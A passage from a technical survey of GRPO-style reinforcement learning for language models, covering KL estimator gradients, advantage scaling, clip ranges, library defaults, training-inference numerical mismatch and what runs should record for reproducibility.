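The average of $k_1$ is the KL divergence by definition, but single values vary widely and can be negative. To derive $k_2$, write $x$ for $k_1$. Then $u = e^{-x}$, which is about $1 - x + x^2/2$ when $x$ is small. Since $u$ averages 1, the average of $x$ must be close to the average of $x^2/2$, which is $k_2$. For $k_3$, we add $u - 1$ to $k_1$. Since $u - 1$ averages zero, adding it doesn't change the expected value, and it usually reduces the variation. $k_3$ is also never negative, because $\log u$ is never greater than $u - 1$.

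Suppose the vocabulary has only two tokens, A and B. The policy gives each a probability of 0.5, while the reference model gives A 0.25 and B 0.75.

| Estimator | Token A | Token B | Average over the policy's samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ | 0.69 | −0.41 | 0.144 |
| $k_2$ | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.161 |
| $k_3$ | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.144 |

The true divergence is 0.144, so $k_1$ and $k_3$ are unbiased and $k_2$ is about 12 percent too high.

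### In the reward or in the loss

OpenAI's early RLHF work subtracted the estimate from the reward. The trainer then treats the estimate as a fixed number, like any other part of the reward, and makes tokens with a high penalty less likely. GRPO instead includes the estimate in the loss and differentiates it. These choices lead to different updates, because the policy affects the average of an estimate $k$ in two ways. It changes the value of $k$ for each token, and it changes how often each token appears:

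$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}[k] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}[\nabla_\theta k] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}[k\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta]$$

Putting the KL estimate $k$ in the loss produces only $\mathbb{E}[\nabla_\theta k]$, because automatic differentiation can't differentiate through the sampling step. Putting it in the reward produces only $\mathbb{E}[k\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta]$. Tang and Munos (2025) pointed out in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* that an unbiased estimate of the divergence can therefore have the wrong gradient. They named TRL, open-instruct and the pseudocode in the GRPO papers as places where this might matter.

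The table shows the size of the error in the two-token example. It gives the gradient with respect to token A's logit, the raw score that the model converts to a probability. The correct gradient of the KL divergence is 0.275.

| Estimator | Gradient in the loss | Gradient in the reward | Sum of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ | 0 | 0.275 | 0.275 |
| $k_2$ | 0.275 | 0.040 | 0.314 |
| $k_3$ | 0.250 | 0.025 | 0.275 |

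In the loss, $k_1$ has an average gradient of zero, so it adds noise without any regularization. The biased estimator $k_2$ has exactly the right gradient there. For $k_3$, the form GRPO uses, the value 0.250 is the gradient of a different quantity, $\text{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$, with the two models swapped. (Tang and Munos call the swapped version "reverse", while other papers use that word for the intended one.)

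The regularizing effect of $k_3$ in the loss comes entirely from $u - 1$, the term that reduces the estimator's variance. Multiplying $u - 1$ by 2 would keep the estimate of the divergence unbiased but double the penalty's gradient.

The two gradients are close in this example because the two models are similar. If the policy's probability for token A rose to 0.99, the correct gradient would be 0.056 and the average gradient of $k_3$ would be 0.74, about 13 times as large. Nearly all of that average would come from samples of token B, which would each contribute about 73, compared with less than 0.01 for each sample of token A. Only 1% of samples would be token B, so a small batch could easily contain none.

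Swapping the divergence also changes the best policy. Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, a correct one with reward 1 and a wrong one with reward 0, and the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5. With $\beta = 0.1$, the best policy under the intended penalty gives the wrong answer about 0.005% of the time. For the swapped divergence, Tang and Munos give the best policy as $\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}/(\lambda - r)$, where the constant $\lambda$ makes the probabilities sum to one. With the same $\beta$, that policy gives the wrong answer about 4.8% of the time.

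An early token also affects which tokens come later, so the correct gradient for a whole completion weights each token's term by its own log-ratio plus those of the tokens after it. If three tokens have log-ratios $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, the first token's term has a weight of $0.1 + 0.2 + 0.7 = 1.0$. A penalty that treats each token separately gives it a weight of 0.1, even if it computes that token's own gradient correctly. Subtracting the summed $k_1$ from the completion's reward accounts for the later tokens.

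### When the wrong gradient matters

Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on MATH problems with $\beta = 0.001$, using either $k_3$ in the loss or the correct token-level gradient. Both runs achieved about the same reward at a given distance from the reference model. They suspect this is because the policy stayed close to the reference model, where the two divergences are nearly equal. They also trained an 8-billion-parameter model to match a 70-billion-parameter one by minimizing the KL divergence alone. These models started far apart, and $k_3$ made little progress. The correct token-level gradient steadily reduced the divergence, and accounting for later tokens as well reduced it faster.

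Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) ran a larger comparison in *A Comedy of Estimators*, testing $k_1$ and $k_3$ in both the reward and the loss. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MATH with values of $\beta$ from 0.05 to 1. Using $k_1$ in the loss made some runs unstable, and using $k_3$ in the reward led to a partial or complete collapse at every $\beta$. The other two combinations were stable, and $k_1$ in the reward, which has the correct gradient, scored higher than $k_3$ in the loss. At $\beta = 0.05$, its average relative advantage on Qwen was 6% on mathematics tests and 19% on college physics, chemistry and biology tests. On Llama, it was 16% on mathematics and 4% on the science tests.

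Part of the gap could come from the strength of the penalty, because the same $\beta$ may restrain the policy more in one position than in the other, and higher values lowered the scores in both. But when Shah and colleagues put either estimator in both positions at once, which also gives the correct gradient, the results again beat $k_3$ in the loss. The bias is therefore a more likely explanation than strength alone.

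Training without a KL penalty worked best in their test on predicting the inputs and outputs of code. But when the rollouts came from much older versions of the policy, runs without a penalty became unstable, and both stable combinations prevented this. TRL's default of 0 is therefore riskier for heavily asynchronous training.

### The DeepSeek-V3.2 correction

DeepSeek's report on V3.2 keeps $k_3$ in the loss but multiplies it by the policy's probability ratio. As Hugging Face gives the formula, the penalty for one token is

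$$\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{old}}}\,\big(u - \log u - 1\big)$$

This ratio is 1 at the first update after sampling, so the value of the penalty doesn't change. Its gradient does, because the ratio also depends on the policy:

$$\nabla_\theta\!\left(\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{old}}}\, k_3\right) = \frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{old}}}\big(\nabla_\theta k_3 + k_3 \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta\big) = \frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{old}}}\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$$

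In the two-token example, the correction adds the missing 0.025 to 0.250, giving the correct 0.275. It works only if the code also differentiates the ratio. An implementation that treated the ratio as a constant would print the same loss but keep the old gradient at the first update, so a developer should compare gradients as well as loss values. The correction still treats each token separately, so it doesn't account for the effect on later tokens.

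*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) obtains the same gradient in a different way. Its code reports the value of $k_3$ but differentiates $k_2$. The resulting gradient is correct when the current policy generated the completions, but it becomes biased after several updates on the same batch because it lacks the importance ratio.

TRL's documentation listed this optional correction as off by default around version 1.6.0 and on by default around version 1.10.0. Pan's *From RL Papers to Framework Code* confirms that by October 2026 the correction applied whenever $\beta$ was above 0. DeepSeek did not publish its $\beta$ for V3.2, so Hugging Face suggests 0.001, the value from DeepSeek-R1.

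### NeMo-RL's delayed adoption

In June 2025, a NeMo-RL developer tried a KL correction and withdrew it. A bug fix made the same correction standard a year later. The correction is from a note by Tang and Munos that also appeared in June 2025, and according to Pan's study, the code of the later fix cites that note.

The lack of a gain is not evidence that the original gradient was right. Tang and Munos also found no clear gain when the policy stayed near its reference model, as it usually does in short runs. A two-token calculation is enough to determine which gradient matches the stated objective, whereas a training experiment tests whether a correction improves scores under particular conditions. Because the fix changed the gradient, NeMo-RL runs from before and after it can differ even with the same KL coefficient.

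### Scaling the advantages

GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each completion's reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation. In TRL, the `scale_rewards` setting can change the divisor to the whole batch's standard deviation or turn the division off. Suppose a batch has a hard question and a medium one, with eight completions each. One completion is correct for the hard question and four are correct for the medium one. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong answer 0. The table shows the advantages, calculated with population standard deviations.

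| Scaling | Hard question, correct | Hard question, wrong | Medium question, correct | Medium question, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group deviation (0.33 and 0.50) | 2.65 | −0.38 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| Batch deviation (0.46) | 1.89 | −0.27 | 1.08 | −1.08 |
| None | 0.88 | −0.13 | 0.50 | −0.50 |

Group scaling changes how much each question counts relative to the others. It makes a correct answer to the hard question count 2.65 times as much as one to the medium question, compared with 1.75 times under the other two options. Batch scaling multiplies every advantage in the batch by the same factor, here 2.16, so it mainly changes the size of the update.

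With rewards of 0 and 1 and large groups, group scaling makes training maximize the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ over the questions instead of the average accuracy, where $p$ is the probability that the policy answers a question correctly. This is because the rewards for a question have standard deviation $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, and dividing the gradient of $p$ by it gives the gradient of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$. Raising $p$ from 1% to 11% adds 0.48 to this quantity, while raising it from 45% to 55% adds only 0.20. Very easy questions get the same extra weight as very hard ones, because the standard deviation is the same for $p$ and $1-p$. Liu and colleagues call this a question-level difficulty bias, and Dr. GRPO removes it by turning the scaling off.

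Turning off advantage scaling makes the advantages depend on the scale of the rewards. Scoring wrong answers −1 instead of 0 would double every unscaled advantage but leave scaled ones unchanged. Scaling also changes the balance between the reward and a KL penalty in the loss, because the trainer divides only the advantage. On the hard question, $\beta = 0.04$ with scaling gives the same balance as $\beta = 0.013$ without it. Someone who turns off scaling and keeps $\beta$ at 0.04 will therefore hold the policy closer to the reference model.

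If a run has several reward functions, the advantages also depend on whether the rewards are scaled before or after they are added. By default, TRL adds the rewards and then scales the total. Suppose four completions score 1, 0, 0 and 0 for correctness and 0, 1, 1 and 0 for format. The first three each total 1 and get the same advantage, 0.58, although only one is correct. GDPO, a method for training with several rewards, scales each reward separately before adding them. That gives 0.73 to the correct completion and 0.42 to the two that have only the right format, before a final scaling over the batch. Users can select this order in TRL with `multi_objective_aggregation="normalize_then_sum"`.

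### Clip ranges

TRL clips symmetrically by default, using $\epsilon = 0.2$ on both sides unless the user sets `epsilon_high`. DAPO raises the upper limit from 1.2 to 1.28, so a token with a positive advantage and a ratio of 1.25 still contributes a gradient, which it would not under the symmetric limit. The lower limit stays at 0.8, so the policy can't suppress tokens any faster.

Published clip ranges vary widely. Hugging Face quotes a clip ratio of 10 from DeepSeek-R1, which limits the probability ratio to between −9 and 11. That ratio can't be negative, so the lower limit never applies, and a token must become 11 times as likely before the upper one does. Copying $\epsilon = 0.2$ into an R1 reproduction would restrict the updates much more than DeepSeek did.

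The standard formula doesn't cap large ratios when the advantage is negative, and raising the upper limit doesn't fix this. If a token has an advantage of −1 and its ratio has risen to 10, the unclipped term is −10 and the clipped term is −1.2. The formula takes the minimum, −10, so a single token can dominate the update. INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model, was trained with an additional limit of 4 on the ratio for this case. TRL offers this limit as `delta`, but it is off by default.

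Another method, SAPO, replaces the hard limits with a smooth function that reduces a token's gradient as its ratio moves away from 1. With SAPO's default setting for positive advantages, the function's slope is 1 at a ratio of 1, 0.94 at 1.5 and 0.42 at 3. Standard clipping with $\epsilon = 0.2$ gives a slope of 0 at both 1.5 and 3.

These clip ranges have no effect when there is only one update per generated batch, so two papers can report different ranges even if their training updates are identical. An early version of Hugging Face's GRPO documentation described this schedule "as in the original paper", and it is still TRL's default.

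### Defaults compared with the GRPO paper

The next table compares the settings in the *DeepSeekMath* experiment with the defaults in Hugging Face's GRPO documentation and in EasyDeL's documentation. The Hugging Face documentation is from June 2026, when the stable version of TRL was 1.6.0, and EasyDeL's is undated.

| Setting | DeepSeekMath, 2024 | TRL 1.6.0, June 2026 | EasyDeL | What a difference changes |
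|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL coefficient | 0.04 | 0 | 0.04 | Objective |
| Loss averaging | Within each completion | Over all tokens | Over all tokens | Objective |
| Advantage scaling | Group deviation | Group deviation | Group deviation | Objective |
| Clip range | Symmetric | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.8 to 1.2 | Tuning |
| Updates per batch | 1 | 1 | 1 | Tuning |

Changing the KL coefficient, even from one positive value to another, changes which policy is best, and lowering it from 0.04 to 0 removes the KL penalty. The averaging rule changes how much each token counts. Advantage scaling changes how much each question counts, unless the choice is only between batch scaling and no scaling. Clipping and the number of updates mostly affect how quickly and safely training approaches its target, but they can still determine whether a run succeeds.

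Users of verl and OpenRLHF must also choose where to apply the KL penalty. The next table draws on an earlier release of verl's Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) documentation, the settings Shah and colleagues listed in December 2025, and the option names in Pan's October 2026 study.

| Choice | TRL | verl | OpenRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty in the loss | `beta` above 0; default 0 | `use_kl_loss=True`; default `False`, coefficient 0.001 | `use_kl_loss` |
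| $k_1$ penalty in the reward | No option in the GRPO trainer | `use_kl_in_reward=True`, `kl_penalty="kl"` | `kl_estimator="k1"`, without `use_kl_loss` |
| Raised upper clipping limit | `epsilon_high` | `clip_ratio_high` | `eps_clip_low_high` |

verl's documentation tells users to turn on `use_kl_loss` for GRPO. Someone who selects GRPO but overlooks this instruction trains without the KL term in the paper's loss. Someone who follows it gets a coefficient of 0.001, one fortieth of DeepSeekMath's. Users can also choose $k_1$, $k_2$ or $k_3$ for this term, so a setting as harmless-looking as `kl` puts $k_1$ in the loss, where its average gradient is zero.

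### What a paper should report

"We used GRPO in TRL" does not fully specify the training objective. Readers also need the exact TRL version, the value of $\beta$, the averaging rule, the advantage scaling, and the reward values for correct and wrong answers. If $\beta$ is above 0, they also need to know which KL estimator the run used, whether the KL penalty was in the reward or the loss, and whether the DeepSeek correction was on.

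Readers can interpret the clip range only if the paper also gives the number of updates per generated batch. In TRL, that number depends on `num_iterations`, `steps_per_generation` and `gradient_accumulation_steps`. The paper should also report any correction for differences between the inference engine and the training code, since TRL applies one by default when vLLM generates the completions.

The sampling defaults can matter as much as the loss. By default, TRL generates eight completions per prompt and stops each one at 256 tokens, while DeepSeekMath uses 64 completions of up to 1,024 tokens. Under TRL's defaults, a sound solution that needs 400 tokens would be cut off before its answer and probably earn no reward. A complete description of a run could read: "TRL 1.6.0, GRPO trainer, $\beta = 0.04$ with $k_3$ in the loss and no correction, mean loss within each completion, group-scaled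 advantages, rewards of 0 and 1, $\epsilon = 0.2$ on both sides, one update per batch, 64 completions of up to 1,024 tokens." Publishing the trainer's full configuration from the start of the run is safer still, because it includes defaults that a written description might omit.

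## Generation engines, numerical precision and software versions

The probability ratios and KL estimates in the previous section assume that the trainer has the exact probability of each sampled token. In most libraries it has only an approximation, because an inference engine such as vLLM or SGLang generates the rollouts and separate training code computes the gradients. The engine generates one token at a time, while the training code processes all the tokens in a finished completion in parallel and keeps intermediate values for the gradients. Libraries use two programs, despite the added complexity, because rollouts take up most of the running time and an inference engine generates them faster.

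### Why identical weights give different probabilities

Computers round the result of every addition, so the order in which a program adds numbers can change the total. BF16, the usual 16-bit format for training, can represent 1 and about 1.0078 but nothing in between. Adding 0.003 to 1 gives 1.003, which BF16 rounds back to 1, and adding another 0.003 gives 1 again. But if the program adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.006, and adding that to 1 gives 1.006, which rounds up to 1.0078.

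A language model performs a huge number of additions for each token, and their order affects how the results are rounded. The order depends on the GPU code (kernels), the number of texts in the batch, and how the program splits the model across GPUs. An inference engine and a training program differ in all three, so they usually assign slightly different probabilities to the same token.

Small differences add up because a completion's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. The table shows the typical ratio between the two programs' probabilities for a whole completion when each token's log-probability differs by 0.001.

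| Completion length | All differences in the same direction | Directions random and independent |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 1.11 | 1.01 |
| 1,000 tokens | 2.72 | 1.03 |
| 8,000 tokens | 2,981 | 1.09 |

Random errors mostly cancel out only if they are small. Differences of 0.01 in random directions already produce a typical ratio of about 2.4 at 8,000 tokens.

### How the mismatch biases training

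Training is on-policy when the model learns from completions generated by its current policy. If separate programs handle generation and training, the policy that generates a completion differs slightly from the one used to compute the gradient, even when the weights are identical, so training is off-policy.

Suppose the training code gives each of two tokens a probability of 0.5, while the inference engine gives them 0.6 and 0.4. Both tokens have an advantage of $+1$, so neither is better and the average gradient should be zero. The gradient with respect to the first token's logit is $+0.5$ when the engine samples the first token and $-0.5$ when it samples the second. The average under the engine's probabilities is $0.6 \times 0.5 - 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.1$. Training therefore makes the first token more likely only because the engine samples it more often. If both advantages were $-1$, training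 would make the first token less likely.

This effect is called drift. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026) explain in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* that GRPO's baseline does not remove it. The baseline makes the advantages for each prompt average to zero, but partway through a completion the expected advantage can still be positive on the way to a correct answer or negative after a mistake.

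PPO's clipped ratio does not reveal the mismatch either. Trainers usually calculate both of its probabilities with the training code, so the ratio equals 1 at the first update whatever probability the inference engine used.

### Measurements with vLLM and FSDP

Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured the mismatch between vLLM, which they used for generation, and FSDP, PyTorch's system for splitting a model across GPUs, which they used for training. They trained Qwen2.5-32B on 32 H100 GPUs. Some tokens had a probability of 1 in vLLM and 0 in FSDP, although both used the same weights.

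Yao and colleagues first suspected vLLM, partly because the version they used could not return the adjusted probabilities it had sampled from. For example, top-p sampling discards the least likely tokens and rescales the rest. If the discarded tokens had a total probability of 0.1, a token with an original probability of 0.45 has a 0.5 chance of being sampled. A trainer that receives 0.45 gets the wrong number even if both programs round identically. Yao and colleagues patched vLLM to return the true sampling probabilities, but their main remedy was truncated importance sampling, described below, which corrects the loss.

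### FP16 and BF16

The number format has a large effect on the mismatch. FP16 and BF16 both use 16 bits, but FP16 uses 10 of them for the fraction and BF16 uses 7. The next FP16 number after 1 is about 1.001, and in the example above, both orders of addition give the same FP16 result. However, FP16 has a smaller range. Its largest value is about 66,000, compared with $3.4 \times 10^{38}$ for BF16, and very small gradients round to zero in FP16 unless the trainer temporarily multiplies the loss by a large factor.

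In *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) sampled 32 answers to each question in two mathematics benchmarks from a 1.5-billion-parameter model and compared the probabilities computed by the training and inference programs. For whole completions, the mismatch was about 24 times smaller with FP16 than with BF16. The model's benchmark scores were similar in BF16, FP16 and 32-bit precision, so the benefit of FP16 comes from closer agreement between the programs rather than better answers.

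They then designed a training test that a sound method should pass. They sampled 40 answers to each MATH problem and kept the 1,460 problems that the model solved between 20% and 80% of the time. Since the model could already solve each of these problems some of the time, training should bring its accuracy close to 100%. They ran each method in two libraries, verl and Oat.

With BF16, GRPO (in its Dr. GRPO form) peaked at 73% in verl and 84% in Oat, then collapsed. Token-level truncated importance sampling raised the peaks to 82% and 88% but did not prevent the collapse. A sequence-level correction stayed stable and reached 95%, but it learned slowly. With FP16, a basic policy gradient reached 99%. It also scored 39% on AIME 2024, compared with 34% for the sequence-level correction in BF16.

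The main test used a small model and measured accuracy on the training problems. But FP16 also trained faster or more stably with a 14-billion-parameter model, with a model from the Llama family, and with LoRA, where the BF16 run collapsed after about 600 steps. Qi and colleagues do not claim FP16 is always best, since very large models may exceed its range.

The differences between algorithms nearly disappeared in FP16. This is the most important finding for comparing published methods, because a ranking obtained in BF16 may partly reflect how well each method tolerates numerical error. The 11-point gap between verl and Oat for the same algorithm is also large enough that it could be mistaken for an improvement in a paper. Qi and colleagues attribute such differences to the libraries' training backends, FSDP and DeepSpeed.

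### Batch-dependent outputs

An inference engine can also give different answers to the same prompt. This often happens even at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most likely token and the answer should not change. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, traces the problem to batch size, the number of requests a server handles at once. Its main argument, quoted by Willison (2025), is that batch size varies with the server's load. A typical pass through a language model contains no operation that depends on the order in which GPU cores finish, which many people had blamed. The same problem affects CPUs and Google's TPUs.

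Batch size matters because kernels split long sums into blocks differently for different batch sizes, according to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). Thinking Machines Lab replaced the kernels for matrix multiplication, attention and normalization with batch-invariant ones, which add in the same order whatever the batch size. SGLang has since built a deterministic mode on this work. In figures from the OpenAI forum thread *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, vLLM produced identical completions with these kernels, but a task took 42 seconds instead of 26.

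Deterministic generation makes a run easier to repeat, since one changed token can alter the rest of a completion, its reward and every later update. It does not by itself remove the rollout-training mismatch, because an engine can return the same probability every time and still differ from the training code. The mismatch disappears only when the engine and the training code compute exactly the same bits. When Thinking Machines Lab achieved this, the KL divergence between the two was zero and training was stable without a correction.

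### Routing in mixture-of-experts models

In a mixture-of-experts model, a router scores the experts (subnetworks) for each token and uses only the highest-scoring few. If the two experts closest to the cutoff score 0.301 and 0.300, and only one can be used, a rounding difference of 0.002 can change which one it is. The token then passes through different weights in the two programs, so a tiny numerical difference can cause a much larger one.

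Qi and colleagues note that mixture-of-experts models usually have a larger mismatch than dense ones. They trained one such model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, with three algorithms, and all three were more stable and reached higher accuracy in FP16 than in BF16. This suggests that better precision helps these models too, but the experiment did not measure how much of the mismatch came from routing.

In rollout routing replay, the inference engine records which experts it used for each token, and the training code uses the same ones. This prevents routing mismatches, but the other rounding differences remain. The engine also has to store 384 expert indices per token for a model with 48 expert layers and eight active experts in each, or about 3 million for an 8,000-token completion.

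### Truncated and masked importance sampling

Importance sampling corrects for the mismatch by multiplying each token's gradient by

$$w_t = \frac{\pi_{\text{train}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{infer}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

where both probabilities use the weights that generated the completion. In the two-token example, the weights are $0.5/0.6 = 0.83$ and $0.5/0.4 = 1.25$. The average gradient becomes $0.6 \times 0.83 \times 0.5 - 0.4 \times 1.25 \times 0.5 = 0$, as it should be.

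A few tokens can have very large weights. Truncated importance sampling replaces $w_t$ with $\min(w_t, C)$, which introduces a small bias but stops any token from dominating the update. Masked importance sampling sets a token's weight to zero if its ratio falls outside a chosen range. The table uses the limits in Hugging Face's example configurations, which are a maximum of 2 for both methods and a minimum of 0.5 for masking.

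| Training probability | Inference probability | Ratio | Truncated weight | Masked weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.90 | 0.30 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |

Both methods can also use a single ratio for a whole completion, the product of its token ratios. Without truncation or masking, this ratio gives an unbiased estimate. Per-token ratios do not, because each corrects for the engine's probability of choosing that token but not for its probability of generating the preceding text.

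The sequence-level ratio, however, has much higher variance. If all 1,000 tokens of a completion have a ratio of 1.002, a token-level correction changes almost nothing, but the sequence-level ratio is $1.002^{1000} \approx 7.4$. A completion with equally small errors in the other direction has a ratio of about 0.14, so the first completion counts more than 50 times as much. Suppose four completions have weights of 7.4, 1, 0.14 and 0.14. The effective sample size, $(\sum w)^2 / \sum w^2$, is about 1.35, so the four provide roughly as much information as 1.35 equally weighted completions. Truncation or masking limits this variance but brings back some bias.

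This trade-off fits the BF16 results above, in which token-level truncation learned quickly and then collapsed, while sequence-level masking was stable but slow.

GRPO implementations of these corrections also need an extra forward pass to compute the training code's probabilities. Qi and colleagues put the extra computation at about 25%, assuming that a backward pass takes twice as much computation as a forward pass. On that assumption, the extra pass increases the original computation by a third and makes up a quarter of the new total. A plain policy gradient avoids the extra pass by dividing the current training probability directly by the engine's.

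Correcting the loss does not change the program that runs the finished model. Training optimizes the model as the training code computes it, but evaluation usually uses an inference engine, so some performance can be lost.

### Numerical error and outdated weights

Asynchronous libraries add another source of mismatch, because the inference engine continues to use old weights while the trainer updates the policy. Li and colleagues separated the two sources by also running the training code with the engine's old weights:

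$$\log \frac{\pi_{\text{train}}^{\text{new}}}{\pi_{\text{infer}}^{\text{old}}} = \log \frac{\pi_{\text{train}}^{\text{new}}}{\pi_{\text{train}}^{\text{old}}} + \log \frac{\pi_{\text{train}}^{\text{old}}}{\pi_{\text{infer}}^{\text{old}}}$$

The first term on the right measures how far the policy has moved, and the second measures the numerical difference between the programs.

Qwen3-0.6B was trained on Countdown, a number puzzle, for 40 steps with three runs per configuration. The generation engine used 8-bit numbers (FP8) in one condition and kept the initial weights throughout in the other. Score centering is a correction that subtracts the engine's average gradient at each token.

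| Correction | Accuracy with an FP8 engine | Accuracy with outdated weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4% | 0.2% |
| Token-level truncated importance sampling | 43.2% | 20.9% |
| Score centering | 46.5% | 12.2% |
| Both | 46.0% | 32.0% |

Training without either kind of mismatch reached 46.5%, and the untrained model scored 8.2%. Score centering worked better than importance sampling for the numerical error and worse for outdated weights. Testing a correction under only one condition therefore gives little evidence of how well it works under the other. The models were very small and the test set had only 64 problems, so the exact ranking could change at a larger scale.

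Li and colleagues found that the numerical difference stayed roughly constant during training. *AIS* (2026), a paper on a correction that adapts to the current mismatch, instead reports that the mismatch changed over time when an 8-billion-parameter model generated its rollouts in FP8. In experiments by Qi and colleagues, the mismatch grew before each collapse, even between programs with identical weights. A constant difference may be typical only of short, stable runs.

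*Beyond Precision* (2026) treats the mismatch as an optimization problem that a suitable learning-rate schedule can fix. If that is right, two studies of the same correction could produce different results just because they used different learning rates.

### Rollouts in lower precision

Some teams accept a larger mismatch because 8-bit generation is faster. *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch in Modern RL Systems* reports that truncated importance sampling stabilizes training even with 8-bit generation. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, recommends measuring the mismatch before using any such shortcut. His test runs the same text from 100 to 500 prompts through the normal and faster engines and rejects the faster one if the KL divergence is 0.05 or more per token.

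When Verma stored the attention cache in FP8, the divergence was 7.61, and the engines' most likely tokens differed roughly 40% of the time. Li and colleagues also used an FP8 cache and trained successfully with a correction, so Verma's failure may have been specific to his model or software. His limit of 0.05 per token is loose for long completions, because at that level the log-probabilities of a 1,000-token completion would differ by about 50 on average, far too much for a sequence-level correction.

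### What the libraries do by default

Importance sampling is now widely available, but most users have to turn it on. The option names below come from Pan's *From RL Papers to Framework Code* and date from October 2026.

| Library | Truncated importance sampling | Masked importance sampling |
|---|---|---|
| TRL | `vllm_importance_sampling_correction` | `vllm_importance_sampling_mode` |
| verl | `rollout_is` | `rollout_rs` |
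| OpenRLHF | `is_correction` | `is_correction_mask` |
| NeMo-RL | `truncated_importance_sampling_ratio` | `seq_mask_tis` |
| ROLL | `tis` | `train_infer_filter` |
| slime | `use_tis` | none |
| AReaL | none | `icepop` |

Only TRL applies truncated importance sampling by default, and only when vLLM generates the rollouts. Its mode setting determines whether the correction truncates or masks, and whether it uses token or sequence ratios. Two teams that run "GRPO with default settings", one in TRL and the other in verl, therefore differ in whether they apply this correction, as well as in their losses. Five of the seven libraries offer routing replay, but none turns it on by default.

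The mismatch is a practical problem for users. Pan found 48 public threads since January 2025 in which someone reported a training failure. The rollout-training mismatch was the most common specific cause given, in 12 threads. Developers of large models use the remedies too. Nemotron 3 Ultra was trained with masked importance sampling, and DeepSeek-V3.2 with a variant of routing replay.

### When a software stack changes

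Verma describes a result about speculative decoding that disappeared between two runs. Speculative decoding speeds up generation by having a small added network, called a draft head, propose several tokens that the main model checks in one pass. The acceptance rate is the share of proposed tokens that the main model accepts. If the check is exact, the main model's output probabilities stay the same and only the speed changes.

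Verma first measured an acceptance rate of about 0.283 with an EAGLE-3 draft head. Later, the same model and draft head gave about 0.0005 under SGLang 0.5.12.post1, without any error message. If the head proposes three tokens at a time, the main model would have accepted an average of 0.85 tokens per pass at first and 0.0015 later. At the later rate, the draft head would have used computing time and saved almost none.

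Verma could not fully recover the command-line settings from the original launch, so he warns that the two runs are not a clean comparison of software versions. Either the new SGLang version or a different setting may have caused the drop. In another chapter of his book, he nevertheless blames SGLang, but the surviving evidence is not enough to establish this. The incident shows that knowing the model and the draft head is not enough to reproduce the number.

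A second failure had a clearer cause. Verma had used AutoAWQ, a library that compresses model weights to 4 bits, and its developers stopped maintaining it. The archived code no longer loaded with version 4.57 of Hugging Face's Transformers library, and one of AutoAWQ's kernels produced invalid numbers. Verma decided repairing the code was not worth the effort. Repeating his AutoAWQ results now requires an old software environment that no longer installs cleanly.

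File names can also misidentify the numerical format used in an experiment. Verma planned one experiment with NVFP4, a 4-bit format from NVIDIA, but vLLM converted NVFP4 weights to BF16 when it loaded them on his H100 GPU. He used another 4-bit format, NF4, instead. The files kept "nvfp4" in their names, so a reader could attribute the result to the wrong format.

### What to record

Verma attaches a file he calls a run manifest to every checkpoint and reported number. The table combines the manifest's main fields with the details that the evidence above shows are important. The loss settings listed at the end of the previous section belong in the same file.

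| What to record | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Exact versions of the training library, inference engine, training backend, PyTorch and CUDA, including patch numbers | A later version changes a default, a kernel or a bug |
| The full launch command and final configuration | Nobody can tell whether the software or a flag changed the result |
| Model revision, and hashes (digital fingerprints) of the tokenizer file and the rendered chat template | The same text becomes different tokens |
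| Number format of the weights, activations, attention cache and last layer in each program | A run gets a label for a format it did not use |
| Type, level and limits of the importance sampling correction, and whether routing replay was on | The same algorithm name covers different gradients |
| How often the inference engine received new weights | Readers can't separate numerical error from outdated weights |
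| GPU type and number, and how each program split the model | Sums run in a different order |
| Sampling settings, and whether the reported probabilities include them | The importance ratios are wrong |
| Dataset revision, filters and random seeds | The model trains on different examples |
| Evaluation script version and raw outputs | Nobody can check how the score was calculated |

A complete record still does not guarantee an identical run, because without deterministic kernels the engine may produce a different token early in the run. Researchers can reduce this problem by saving the first few batches of rollouts with their token IDs, the engine's log-probabilities and the rewards. Another team can then recompute the first updates without generating new rollouts. Huang's team used saved rollouts in this way to trace a discrepancy with OpenAI's code to the Adam optimizer.

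## Whether reported gains survive fair baselines and repeated runs

Two runs with the same recorded configuration can end with different scores. To tell whether a new method helped, researchers need to know how much such runs vary, and they need a fair score for the model or method they compare it with. Audits published since 2025 have found many papers on reasoning and factuality that lack one or the other.

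### How many runs a gain needs

Suppose two training methods' scores each vary across random seeds with a standard deviation of 1 point. If each method is run once, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1^2 + 1^2} = 1.41$ points. A 2-point gain is only 1.4 standard deviations, and two equally good methods would differ by at least that much about 16% of the time.

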